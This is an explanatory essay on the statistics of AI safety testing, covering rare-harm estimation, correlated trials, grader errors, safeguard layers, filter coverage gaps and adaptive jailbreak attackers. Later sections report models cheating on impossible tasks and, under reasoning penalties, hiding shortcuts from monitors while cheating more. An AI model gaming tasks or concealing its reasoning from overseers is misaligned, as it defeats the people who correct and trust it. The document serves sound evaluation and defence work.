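Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary tests can miss rare harmful answers. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Even rare grading errors can inflate this second figure. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of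 requests appear to have produced harm, even if every answer were harmless.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such small probabilities from fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer to correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful result. Averaging these weights over all the answers gives an estimate for the original model. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

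Using only 500 answers is impressive next to the 30,000 clean trials in the table, but those answers produce an estimate, whereas the 30,000 trials support an upper bound. If the original model can fail in a way that the altered version rarely does, the 500 answers may contain no example of that failure, and nothing will show that the estimate is too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is too few to confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability for a request by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request is little help in predicting the rate for the requests that users will actually make.

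Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation between requests. They first measure the probability that each request in a test set produces the harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the danger comes from the few largest. They found that the largest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases, so they can predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

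Suppose that the worst request in a test of 1,000 has a 1% chance of producing harm, and that the worst in a typical batch of 100 has a 0.1% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −4.6 and −6.9, so a tenfold increase in requests moved the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If the pattern continues, the logarithm for the worst of 10,000 requests will be −3.1, which is a probability of 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the values so that this pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values, and extend it.

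They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten worst.

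Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate that without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated full answers and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

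The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. A developer might meet this assumption for ordinary users by sampling from past conversations, but attackers change their requests when they see what works, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They expect the pattern to continue at larger scales, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones spans six.

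The forecasts also come without error estimates, which the researchers list as future work. A release rule requires an upper bound on the risk, so a low forecast alone can't satisfy the rule, however few harmful results the test produced. A high forecast is more useful. If a model has passed every trial but the worst requests found grow steadily more dangerous as more are tested, the developer has a reason to fix the model before a billion real requests include something worse.

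## How much do results depend on seeds, prompts and graders?

The formulas for rare behaviours assume independent trials, which safety tests seldom have. Evaluators usually write a limited set of scenarios and run each one several times, so if one scenario is easy to exploit, the model misbehaves in many of its runs. Fifty scenarios run 20 times each give 1,000 outputs, but these may carry no more information than about 149 independent ones. The measured rate also depends on how evaluators word the prompts, what software surrounds the model and who grades the answers, and a confidence interval that assumes independent trials doesn't account for any of these effects.

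### Seven sources of variation

A language model picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can refuse a request once and help with it the next time. The sampling seed fixes these picks, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different verdicts on different tries, such as refusal on one and partial help on another. Requests about copyright were by far the least stable.

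Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely next word, but it doesn't remove the variation. Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests still got different verdicts across seeds, probably because of hardware rounding differences and inconsistent grading. A temperature of zero can also change the behaviour being tested. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that one programming model solved 31% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

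The choice of scenarios often matters more than the sampling of answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) broke down the variation in five models' quality scores by source. For every model, scores varied more between scenarios than between repeated answers to the same scenario.

Rewording a scenario can also change the result. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) wrote 24 scenarios of biomedical misuse and framed each in four ways. The share of answers that disclosed detailed technical content, averaged over five deployed systems, ranged from 25.8% to 43.2% depending on the framing.

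For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the surrounding software can matter as much as the model. Bjarnason and his co-authors ran the model Devstral-2 on the same programming tasks with two sets of tools, and it solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other. Even with identical tools, an agent may finish a task in one run but not in another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), this happened with 42% of the configurations tested on a task. A crashed agent does no harm, so if evaluators count crashes as safe results in a release test, they will underestimate the rate of harmful behavior.

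The choice of grader also affects results. When Larsen had a different language model judge the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with changing verdicts rose from 27.3% to 32%.

A company that hosts a model can also change its filters, hidden instructions or software without changing the model's name. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet, with the same configuration. Results varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks in one round and on 46% in the other, which used 50 of those tasks. A random draw of 50 would have included about 13 unstable tasks, not 23. An unlucky choice of tasks or a change in the hosted model could explain the gap, and outsiders can't easily tell which. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that results from an API may not hold for the chatbot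 that most people use.

The last source of variation is the training seed, which determines random choices such as the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Training twice with the same recipe but different seeds produces two different models.

### One model or a training method

*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on how ambiguous "sample size" can be. His example is a test with 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 samples per question and one trained model. The sample includes many questions and answers if the claim is about how the model behaves, but the sample size is one if the claim is about the method that produced the model.

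Suppose a developer trains five models with the same safety method and different seeds, and their true rates of harmful answers are 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.5% and 3%. Under a 2% limit, the developer could release any of the first four, but it couldn't claim that the method reliably produces models below the limit. A release decision concerns one finished model, so the test doesn't have to account for the others.

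A test result may no longer apply after an update. Further training changes the weights and produces a new model, which the old result doesn't cover. New filters, instructions or tools change the deployed system even if the weights stay the same. A developer that wants advance approval for monthly updates would need evidence from several training runs, because the approval would depend on its method and not just on one model. Otherwise it should repeat the test for each update. It could also run a short daily check on the hosted product to catch unannounced changes.

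### More runs or more scenarios

Suppose evaluators run each of c scenarios m times and average the results. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, is:

variance = (B + W/m) / c

B is the variance between the scenarios' true rates, and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Running each scenario more times shrinks only the W term, while adding scenarios shrinks both terms.

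Evaluators can express the same thing with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), which measures how alike two runs of the same scenario tend to be. It is 0 if every scenario has the same true rate and 1 if each scenario always gives the same result. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. With 20 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 1,000 outputs are about as informative as 149 independent ones.

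| Scenarios | Runs of each | Outputs | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Worth in independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 30.7 | 163 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

No matter how many times evaluators run the 50 scenarios, the outputs will never give a more precise estimate than about 167 (50/0.3) independent outputs would. Miller gives an example with a similar correlation, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs still help evaluators find out how bad the worst scenarios are.

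The invented correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore gave as much information as 407 independent ones. In the Sonnet tests on 87 tasks, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.78. At that level, five runs of each task, or 435 in total, would give as much information as about 106 independent runs.

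Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test that finds no harmful outputs. Treating 1,000 harmless outputs as 149 independent ones raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.3% to about 2%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this substitution a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own harm rate drawn from a smooth distribution. With ρ = 0.3, that model gives a bound of about 1%. If harm instead came from a few scenarios that each failed about 30% of the time, the bound would be 1.8%.

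All these bounds require a value for ρ, and evaluators can't estimate it from a test with no harmful results. They would have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. Without an assumption about ρ, the 1,000 clean outputs support only an upper bound of 5.8% on the rate, the same as 50 clean trials would.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller, who works at Anthropic, introduced clustered standard errors to language model evaluation from the social sciences. They let evaluators account for correlated results without choosing a value of ρ:

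SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of results, x̄ is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the error grows. Miller applied this formula to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, with only about three questions per passage, the clustered error was 10% larger than the ordinary one.

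Bowyer and colleagues later showed in simulations that clustered intervals are still too narrow in small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, because clustered standard errors underestimate uncertainty below that number. Many tests of dangerous behaviour have fewer than 50, including the one with 24 biomedical scenarios. When no output is harmful, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, as the ordinary one does.

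NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes intervals for a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from intervals for its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. For the fixed set, differences between questions add no uncertainty, so repeated runs are enough to calculate the interval. A release decision needs the wider measure because attackers will write their own requests. NIST recommends mixed models, a statistical method that estimates variation between questions separately from variation within them. This method can give narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions.

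Evaluators also have to choose what to count as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases where the model's response was worse than a standard refusal. This supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response, but users receive individual answers, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. When an expert attacker adapts each message to the last reply, Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages.

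### A source of variation that three seeds hid

A small pilot can be badly misleading about which source of variation matters. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from a store of notes and add their answers to it, which lets false notes multiply. Each seed set the topic and the planted falsehood, so it determined the scenario rather than the randomness in training or sampling. The study ran five models on each seed.

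| Share of variance | 3 seeds (15 runs) | 9 seeds (45 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Between seeds | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Between models | 94.4% | 14.2% |
| Remainder | 3.6% | 17.0% |

With three seeds, the outcome seemed to depend almost entirely on the model, but with nine it depended mostly on the topic. All five models' notes ended up largely false on four topics and stayed mostly clean on the other five. Runs on the same seed had a correlation of 0.69, which gave a design effect of 3.75, so the 45 runs gave as much information as 12 independent runs. The model that had looked cleanest on the first three seeds averaged 15% false notes on those seeds and 73% on seven new ones.

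Chen and colleagues concluded that they should have run more seeds instead of testing more models. An evaluator planning a release test faces the same choice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends starting with two or three runs of each task to see how much the results vary. This is sensible if the pilot covers dozens of tasks, but a pilot with three scenarios could easily miss the main source of variation, no matter how many times the evaluators ran each one.

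### How grader errors distort a low rate

Graders sometimes flag harmless answers and sometimes miss harmful ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the effect on the measured rate:

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers flagged

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of harmless answers. The measured rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, so the model would fail a 2% limit that it actually meets. When harm is rare, false flags can outnumber real cases even if the grader flags only a small share of harmless answers. A lenient grader can instead make a model look safer than it is. If it caught only half of harmful answers and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, a model with a true rate of 3% would have a measured rate of about 1.6% and might pass.

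Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the calculation with a formula from 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − share of harmless flagged) / (share of harmful caught − share of harmless flagged)

In the first example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. But evaluators have to estimate the grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human ones. If the grader flagged 4 of 200 answers that humans had judged harmless, its real rate of false flags could be from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected rate could then be as high as 2.6% or below zero. Lee and colleagues therefore include this uncertainty in their confidence interval.

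Some graders are too inaccurate to measure low rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two review comments made the same point, and it wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs that didn't. Any measured rate below 3.2% was therefore corrected to zero. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges of attacks on AI models did only slightly better than chance on average and greatly overstated the attacks' success. With a grader that poor, the denominator of the correction formula is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable.

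A measured rate of zero can be just as misleading. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged no defects in a batch of customer transactions where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover those defects from the judge's verdicts, so a rate of zero is weak evidence unless humans have checked how often the grader misses defects.

Asking the same grader again doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated that even unlimited ratings from one grader model were worth only 1.04 to 3.13 independent ratings, depending on the model and set-up. Evaluators may also need to check the grader again for each new model they test, since the grader may make different errors on answers written in a different style.

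Having experts read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest is often simpler. In the example with a 2.9% measured rate, experts would read only 29 flagged answers per thousand, and this would remove the false flags. Missed cases are harder to correct for. In the invented profile for the hospital example, experts found one miss, which suggested about five in all, but the upper confidence bound on the miss rate allows for 23. Adding 23 to the 20 known cases would give a rate of nearly 2.2%, above the 2% limit, so the developer would need to have experts read many more of the unflagged answers.

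Misses are more serious for a release rule than false flags because they can let a dangerous model pass, while false flags mainly delay the developer. A regulator could reasonably let developers skip the correction for false flags but require an allowance for misses.

### Three levels of reproducibility

Someone can check a result by rerunning the test, building a new test of the same danger, or asking whether the release decision would be the same. Each check requires different records.

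| Check | Question | What the developer should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Does the same test give a similar rate again? | The exact model version, prompts, instructions, filters and tools; temperature and seeds; the grader's version and instructions; every output and verdict, with dates |
| Rebuild | Does another team's test of the same danger give a similar rate? | The definition of the behaviour; the assumed attackers and how much effort they make; how evaluators chose the scenarios; the grading rules, with examples that humans have labelled |
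| Decision | Does the release rule lead to the same result? | The limit, confidence level and formula for the bound; the planned number of scenarios and runs; rules for crashed runs; proof that all of these date from before the test |

A rerun should agree with the original within sampling error, but it will rarely match exactly. Chen and colleagues accidentally repeated an experiment with the same seeds and a temperature of zero. The result changed by one run in 15 in two of the three conditions, and none of their conclusions changed. Rerunning a test on a hosted model requires the company to keep the old version available. If it doesn't, others can still regrade the saved outputs. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping results for each question, which would also let outsiders estimate ρ. Kaur found that none of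 nine public documents on frontier models reported how strongly the results were correlated.

A rerun repeats any flaw in the original scenarios, so it provides little evidence that the test measures the right thing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from a single programme at the evaluation group METR. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so Costa doesn't count them as independent replications. A rebuilt test needs a separate team to write its own scenarios, preferably without seeing the originals.

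Two tests can also give different rates and still lead to the same decision. Under a 2% limit, upper bounds of 0.9% and 1.6% both allow release, while bounds of 1.9% and 2.1% lead to opposite decisions despite being closer together. If the company hosts the model and can withdraw it, a regulator might accept a rerun before release and a rebuilt test soon afterwards, but it makes sense to wait for the rebuilt test before releasing downloadable weights.

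## How is the effect of a safeguard or training change measured?

Evaluators measure the effect of a safeguard by running the same scenarios on the same model with and without it. The release rule needs only the residual rate, which is how often the behaviour occurs with the safeguard in place. The rate without the safeguard shows how dangerous the model would be if the safeguard failed, missed some traffic or was removed.

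### The controlled comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know what a new output filter achieves. Evaluators run 200 attack scenarios once without the filter and once with it, and keep the model version, tools, prompts and grader the same. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Harmful with the filter | Harmless with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without the filter | 14 | 26 | 40 |
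| Harmless without the filter | 2 | 158 | 160 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The filter cut the rate from 20% to 8%. Evaluators can report this as a difference of 12 percentage points or as a ratio of 0.4, which means 60% fewer harmful results. Both figures need an interval. For the difference, the standard error depends on the scenarios whose outcome changed:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of scenarios that were harmful only without the filter (26), c is the number that were harmful only with it (2), and n is 200. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 7 to 17 points. The interval for the ratio is about 0.27 to 0.60, so the filter prevents between 40% and 73% of the harmful results.

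If the evaluators had used a different set of 200 scenarios for each condition, the interval for the difference would have run from about 5 to 19 points. They would have needed nearly twice as many scenarios to match the precision of the paired test. Some scenarios are easier to exploit than others, with or without a filter, and running each one in both conditions removes much of that variation from the comparison.

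The two scenarios that were harmful only with the filter may be due to chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Evaluators can check this by running each scenario several times with and without the filter and comparing that scenario's average results.

A training change takes more work to measure because the developer can't switch it off. They have to train two models from the same starting point, one with the change and one without. To support a claim about the training method, they would need several such pairs, trained with different seeds.

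Anthropic has published comparisons of this kind for a very simple intervention, an instruction telling the model not to cheat. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete honestly, which made cheating tempting. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these cheating rates:

| Model and task | Without the instruction | With it | Relative change |
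|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% | −47% |
| Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | −17% |
| Mythos Preview, impossible tasks on a computer screen | 13.3% | 3.8% | −71% |
| Opus 4.6, impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% | +32% |

The same instruction worked well on Mythos Preview but seems to have backfired on Opus 4.6. The increase on Opus 4.6 could be noise, since with 100 independent trials in each condition, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 20. Still, a developer that assumed the effect measured on Mythos Preview applied to Opus 4.6 would have been badly wrong, so each new model needs its own comparison.

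An intervention can also work for one danger and not another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers defences against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the transcripts of an existing one. A copy made this way may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. One defence replaces some of the text the model writes between tool calls with a shorter paraphrase. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic measured its defences by training base models on real transcripts and testing what they had learned. The defences clearly reduced the gains on coding and hacking tests, but the results for biology were mixed.

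### The rate that remains

A 60% reduction sounds impressive, but the filter in the example would fail a 2% limit easily. Its residual rate is 8%, with an upper confidence bound of about 12%. How large a reduction the developer needs depends on the rate without the safeguard, p₀:

required reduction = 1 − L / p₀

If the limit is 2%, a model that does the harmful thing 20% of the time needs that rate cut by 90%. A model that does it 62% of the time, like the unprotected model in the invented hospital profile, needs a cut of about 97%. These are minimums, because the upper bound on the rate, not just the rate, has to be below the limit. A model with an unprotected rate of 1% may need no safeguard.

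Relative reductions can mislead when a developer upgrades its model. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If 20% of attacks succeed against the old model without the filter, 1% succeed with it. If the new model is more capable and 60% succeed without the filter, 3% succeed with it. The developer could truthfully report that the filter still stops 95% of these attacks, although the success rate with the filter has tripled.

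Evaluators also measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests, because a filter that blocked every request would have a residual rate of zero but make the product useless. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* examined the effect of supervised fine-tuning, a training stage in which a model learns from example answers. The researchers tracked unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful, cheating on a programming task and several other behaviours. They also used an automated grader to check answers to 50,000 randomly chosen user prompts, and warned that many of the problems it flagged were probably false alarms.

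Developers sometimes loosen a safeguard because it blocks too much. For example, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 to interrupt fewer harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful material. Under a measured-risk rule, the developer would also have to measure the new residual rate and show that its upper bound was still below the limit.

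### Layers of protection

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for business customers, lists the model's training, fixed filters, instructions to the model, adjustable content filters and a further check in which Gemini acts as the filter. If an attack has to get past every layer, the layers together can protect much better than any one of them alone.

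Suppose there are two layers, and each lets through 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is:

share past both = share past the first × share of those that also get past the second

If the layers fail independently, the last term is 10% and the total is 1%. But as with redundant software, an attack that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next.

Suppose that 20% of attacks are well disguised and the rest are crude. Each of the two layers lets through 45% of the disguised attacks and 1.25% of the crude ones, which averages 10%. Even if the layers miss attacks of each type independently, about 4% of all attacks get past both, four times the 1% found by multiplying the two averages. An attacker who uses only disguised attacks succeeds 20% of the time. In the worst case, both layers miss the same attacks and the second adds nothing.

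Safeguard layers are more likely to miss the same attacks if they are built alike. A filter based on Gemini may misread a disguised request for the same reason as the Gemini model it protects. A developer could reduce this overlap by using different models, training them on different data or giving them different information. For example, one filter could examine a user's whole history and another only the latest answer. The developer would still have to measure the overlap, either by attacking the whole system or by collecting attacks that get past the first layer and trying them on the second.

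Adding a safeguard layer can make protection worse if the layers have to agree before anyone acts. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of AI agents with an automated system that flags suspicious actions, then filters the flags so that researchers read only about 50 cases a week. thezvi (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems. If the flagging stage catches 90% of problems and the filter keeps 40% of those, the system catches only 36%, so reporting the 90% alone would badly overstate the protection.

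### Coverage

A safeguard protects only the traffic that passes through it. Suppose that unprotected traffic has a harm rate of 20%, protected traffic has a rate of 0.5%, and 95% of traffic is protected. The overall rate is:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.475%

Suppose a filter covers 95% of traffic, and the rate of harmful responses is 0.5% with the filter and 20% without it. The overall rate is then about 1.5%, about three times the rate that evaluators would measure if they tested only the protected product. The unprotected 5% of traffic causes about two-thirds of the harm. A perfect filter would lower the overall rate only to 1%, whereas extending the existing filter to 99.5% of traffic would lower it to about 0.6%.

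The calculation also assumes that attackers use the unprotected route only as often as other users do. If half of them used it, their overall success rate would be about 10%. Coverage therefore needs to be measured as the share of attacks the safeguard applies to, which may be much lower than the share of ordinary requests it applies to.

Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a gap of this kind. Blocking classifiers are separate models that stop an answer if they detect dangerous content. Anthropic began using them against biological weapons in May 2025. That same month, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that its protections met the company's standard. But the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon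 filters off* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026. It affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody saw the requests that the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the saved conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse.

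Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This seems reasonable, partly because most of the conversations were short, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having missed few harmful ones. Even so, Anthropic raised its assessment of the weapons risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said that finding the gap made it more likely that similar ones existed. It also raised its rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

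A coverage figure would probably have hidden the problem. The affected traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, which would be 0.04% of the total at a company that handled a billion requests a day. Measured coverage would then be above 99.9%. But Anthropic says that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that some vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. The February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

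Developers can look for such gaps by sending known harmful requests through every route to a model, including those that contractors, testers and employees use, and checking that the safeguards respond. They would need to repeat this after each software change. It would also help to have a separate system log whether the classifier ran on each request, so that if a setting disabled the classifier, the log would show which requests went unchecked.

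The effect of monitoring also depends on how much traffic the monitors examine. ai.rud.is lists the shares of Anthropic's internal traffic that its monitors examined, which ranged from all of some kinds of agent use down to 0.02% of other traffic. According to the same post, the cybersecurity incidents behind the change in the misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that the monitors sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor that recognised every harmful action it examined would have only an 18% chance of catching at least one of 100 such actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

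### Attackers who adapt

Many safeguard tests use a fixed list of attacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for instance, describes an internal set of jailbreak templates, each sent as a single message. xAI found that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even with these templates. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and it lets a developer compare two versions of a filter fairly. But the filter would probably perform worse in real use than in the test.

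A safeguard's test score can overstate the protection it provides, partly because the developer has usually seen the attacks before. If engineers adjust a filter until it blocks the attacks on a list, its score on that list will improve faster than its protection against new attacks. Holding back some attacks until the final test reduces this problem, but those attacks may still resemble the rest.

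Real attackers also adapt to the safeguard. Suppose a filter stops 995 of 1,000 known jailbreaks, which gives a residual rate of 0.5% with an upper bound of about 1%. An attacker who discovers the five that work will stop using the others and may publish those five. Anyone who copies them will then succeed nearly every time until the developer repairs the filter. The upper bound was correct for attacks chosen at random from the same source, but it doesn't limit the success rate of attackers who choose the jailbreaks that work.

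Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that defences against prompt injection that did well against basic attacks became much less effective once the attacks adapted to them. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 could be jailbroken for under $300. This suggests that safeguards that do well against a fixed list of attacks may similarly fail against determined attackers, though xAI's card covers a different model.

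In a more realistic test, skilled testers get a description of the safeguard and a fixed budget of time or money, and they can learn from each refusal. Evaluators can still compare results with and without the safeguard, but they should randomly assign different testers to each condition, because a tester who attacked both versions could apply what they learned from one to the other.

The result still depends on who the attackers are. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks in Anthropic's models than the company's other sources. A safeguard tested only by those other sources would have looked stronger. In a statement quoted in the same post, Anthropic says it wants its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Nobody can test against the best possible attacker, so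 a developer should state how much attacker skill and effort it assumed when reporting a residual rate.

### When only the measure improves

An intervention can improve a measurement without improving the behaviour being measured. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to catch cheating. In one small training run, unconnected with any released model, Google accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts in its written reasoning as well as in its results.

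A training change can look successful if it is judged only by the model's reasoning, even when cheating increases. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

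If those signs are a fair guide to the amount of cheating, the model took about 126 shortcuts by the end of training for every 100 it took at the start. The number it never mentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the model was also using far fewer of the telltale words when it discussed a shortcut. A monitor that searched for those words would have missed much of the cheating.

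Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, and open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. It was one small run, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

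Other developers have had related problems. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to cheat on training tasks. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models still cheated but wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the task honestly, even though the penalty didn't target the reasoning. Anthropic accidentally exposed the models' reasoning to grading in 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, as thezvi reports.

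Evaluators can guard against this by judging an intervention on something it did not train or filter. For a penalty on cheating, they could inspect the finished code for signs of tampering, regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. For a filter that searches for dangerous words, they could ask experts whether the answers that get through would help an attacker. These checks won't catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

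### Downloadable weights

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. The public can use Fable 5, which has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anthropic can treat them as two products because it runs both on its own machines. If it published the weights, anyone could download them and run the model without the classifiers.

A developer that publishes weights should therefore get no credit for filters, account bans or monitoring that it runs itself. The model in the hospital profile could meet a 2% limit as a hosted product, but would exceed it by a factor of about 31 as a download.

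Refusal training deserves a little more credit because it changes the weights themselves. It will deter a casual user who runs the model as published. But one skilled user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and share the altered model, which takes no more skill to use than the original. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused dangerous biology requests even without its filters was an improvement for a hosted product, but its refusals would be much weaker evidence of safety if OpenAI published the weights.

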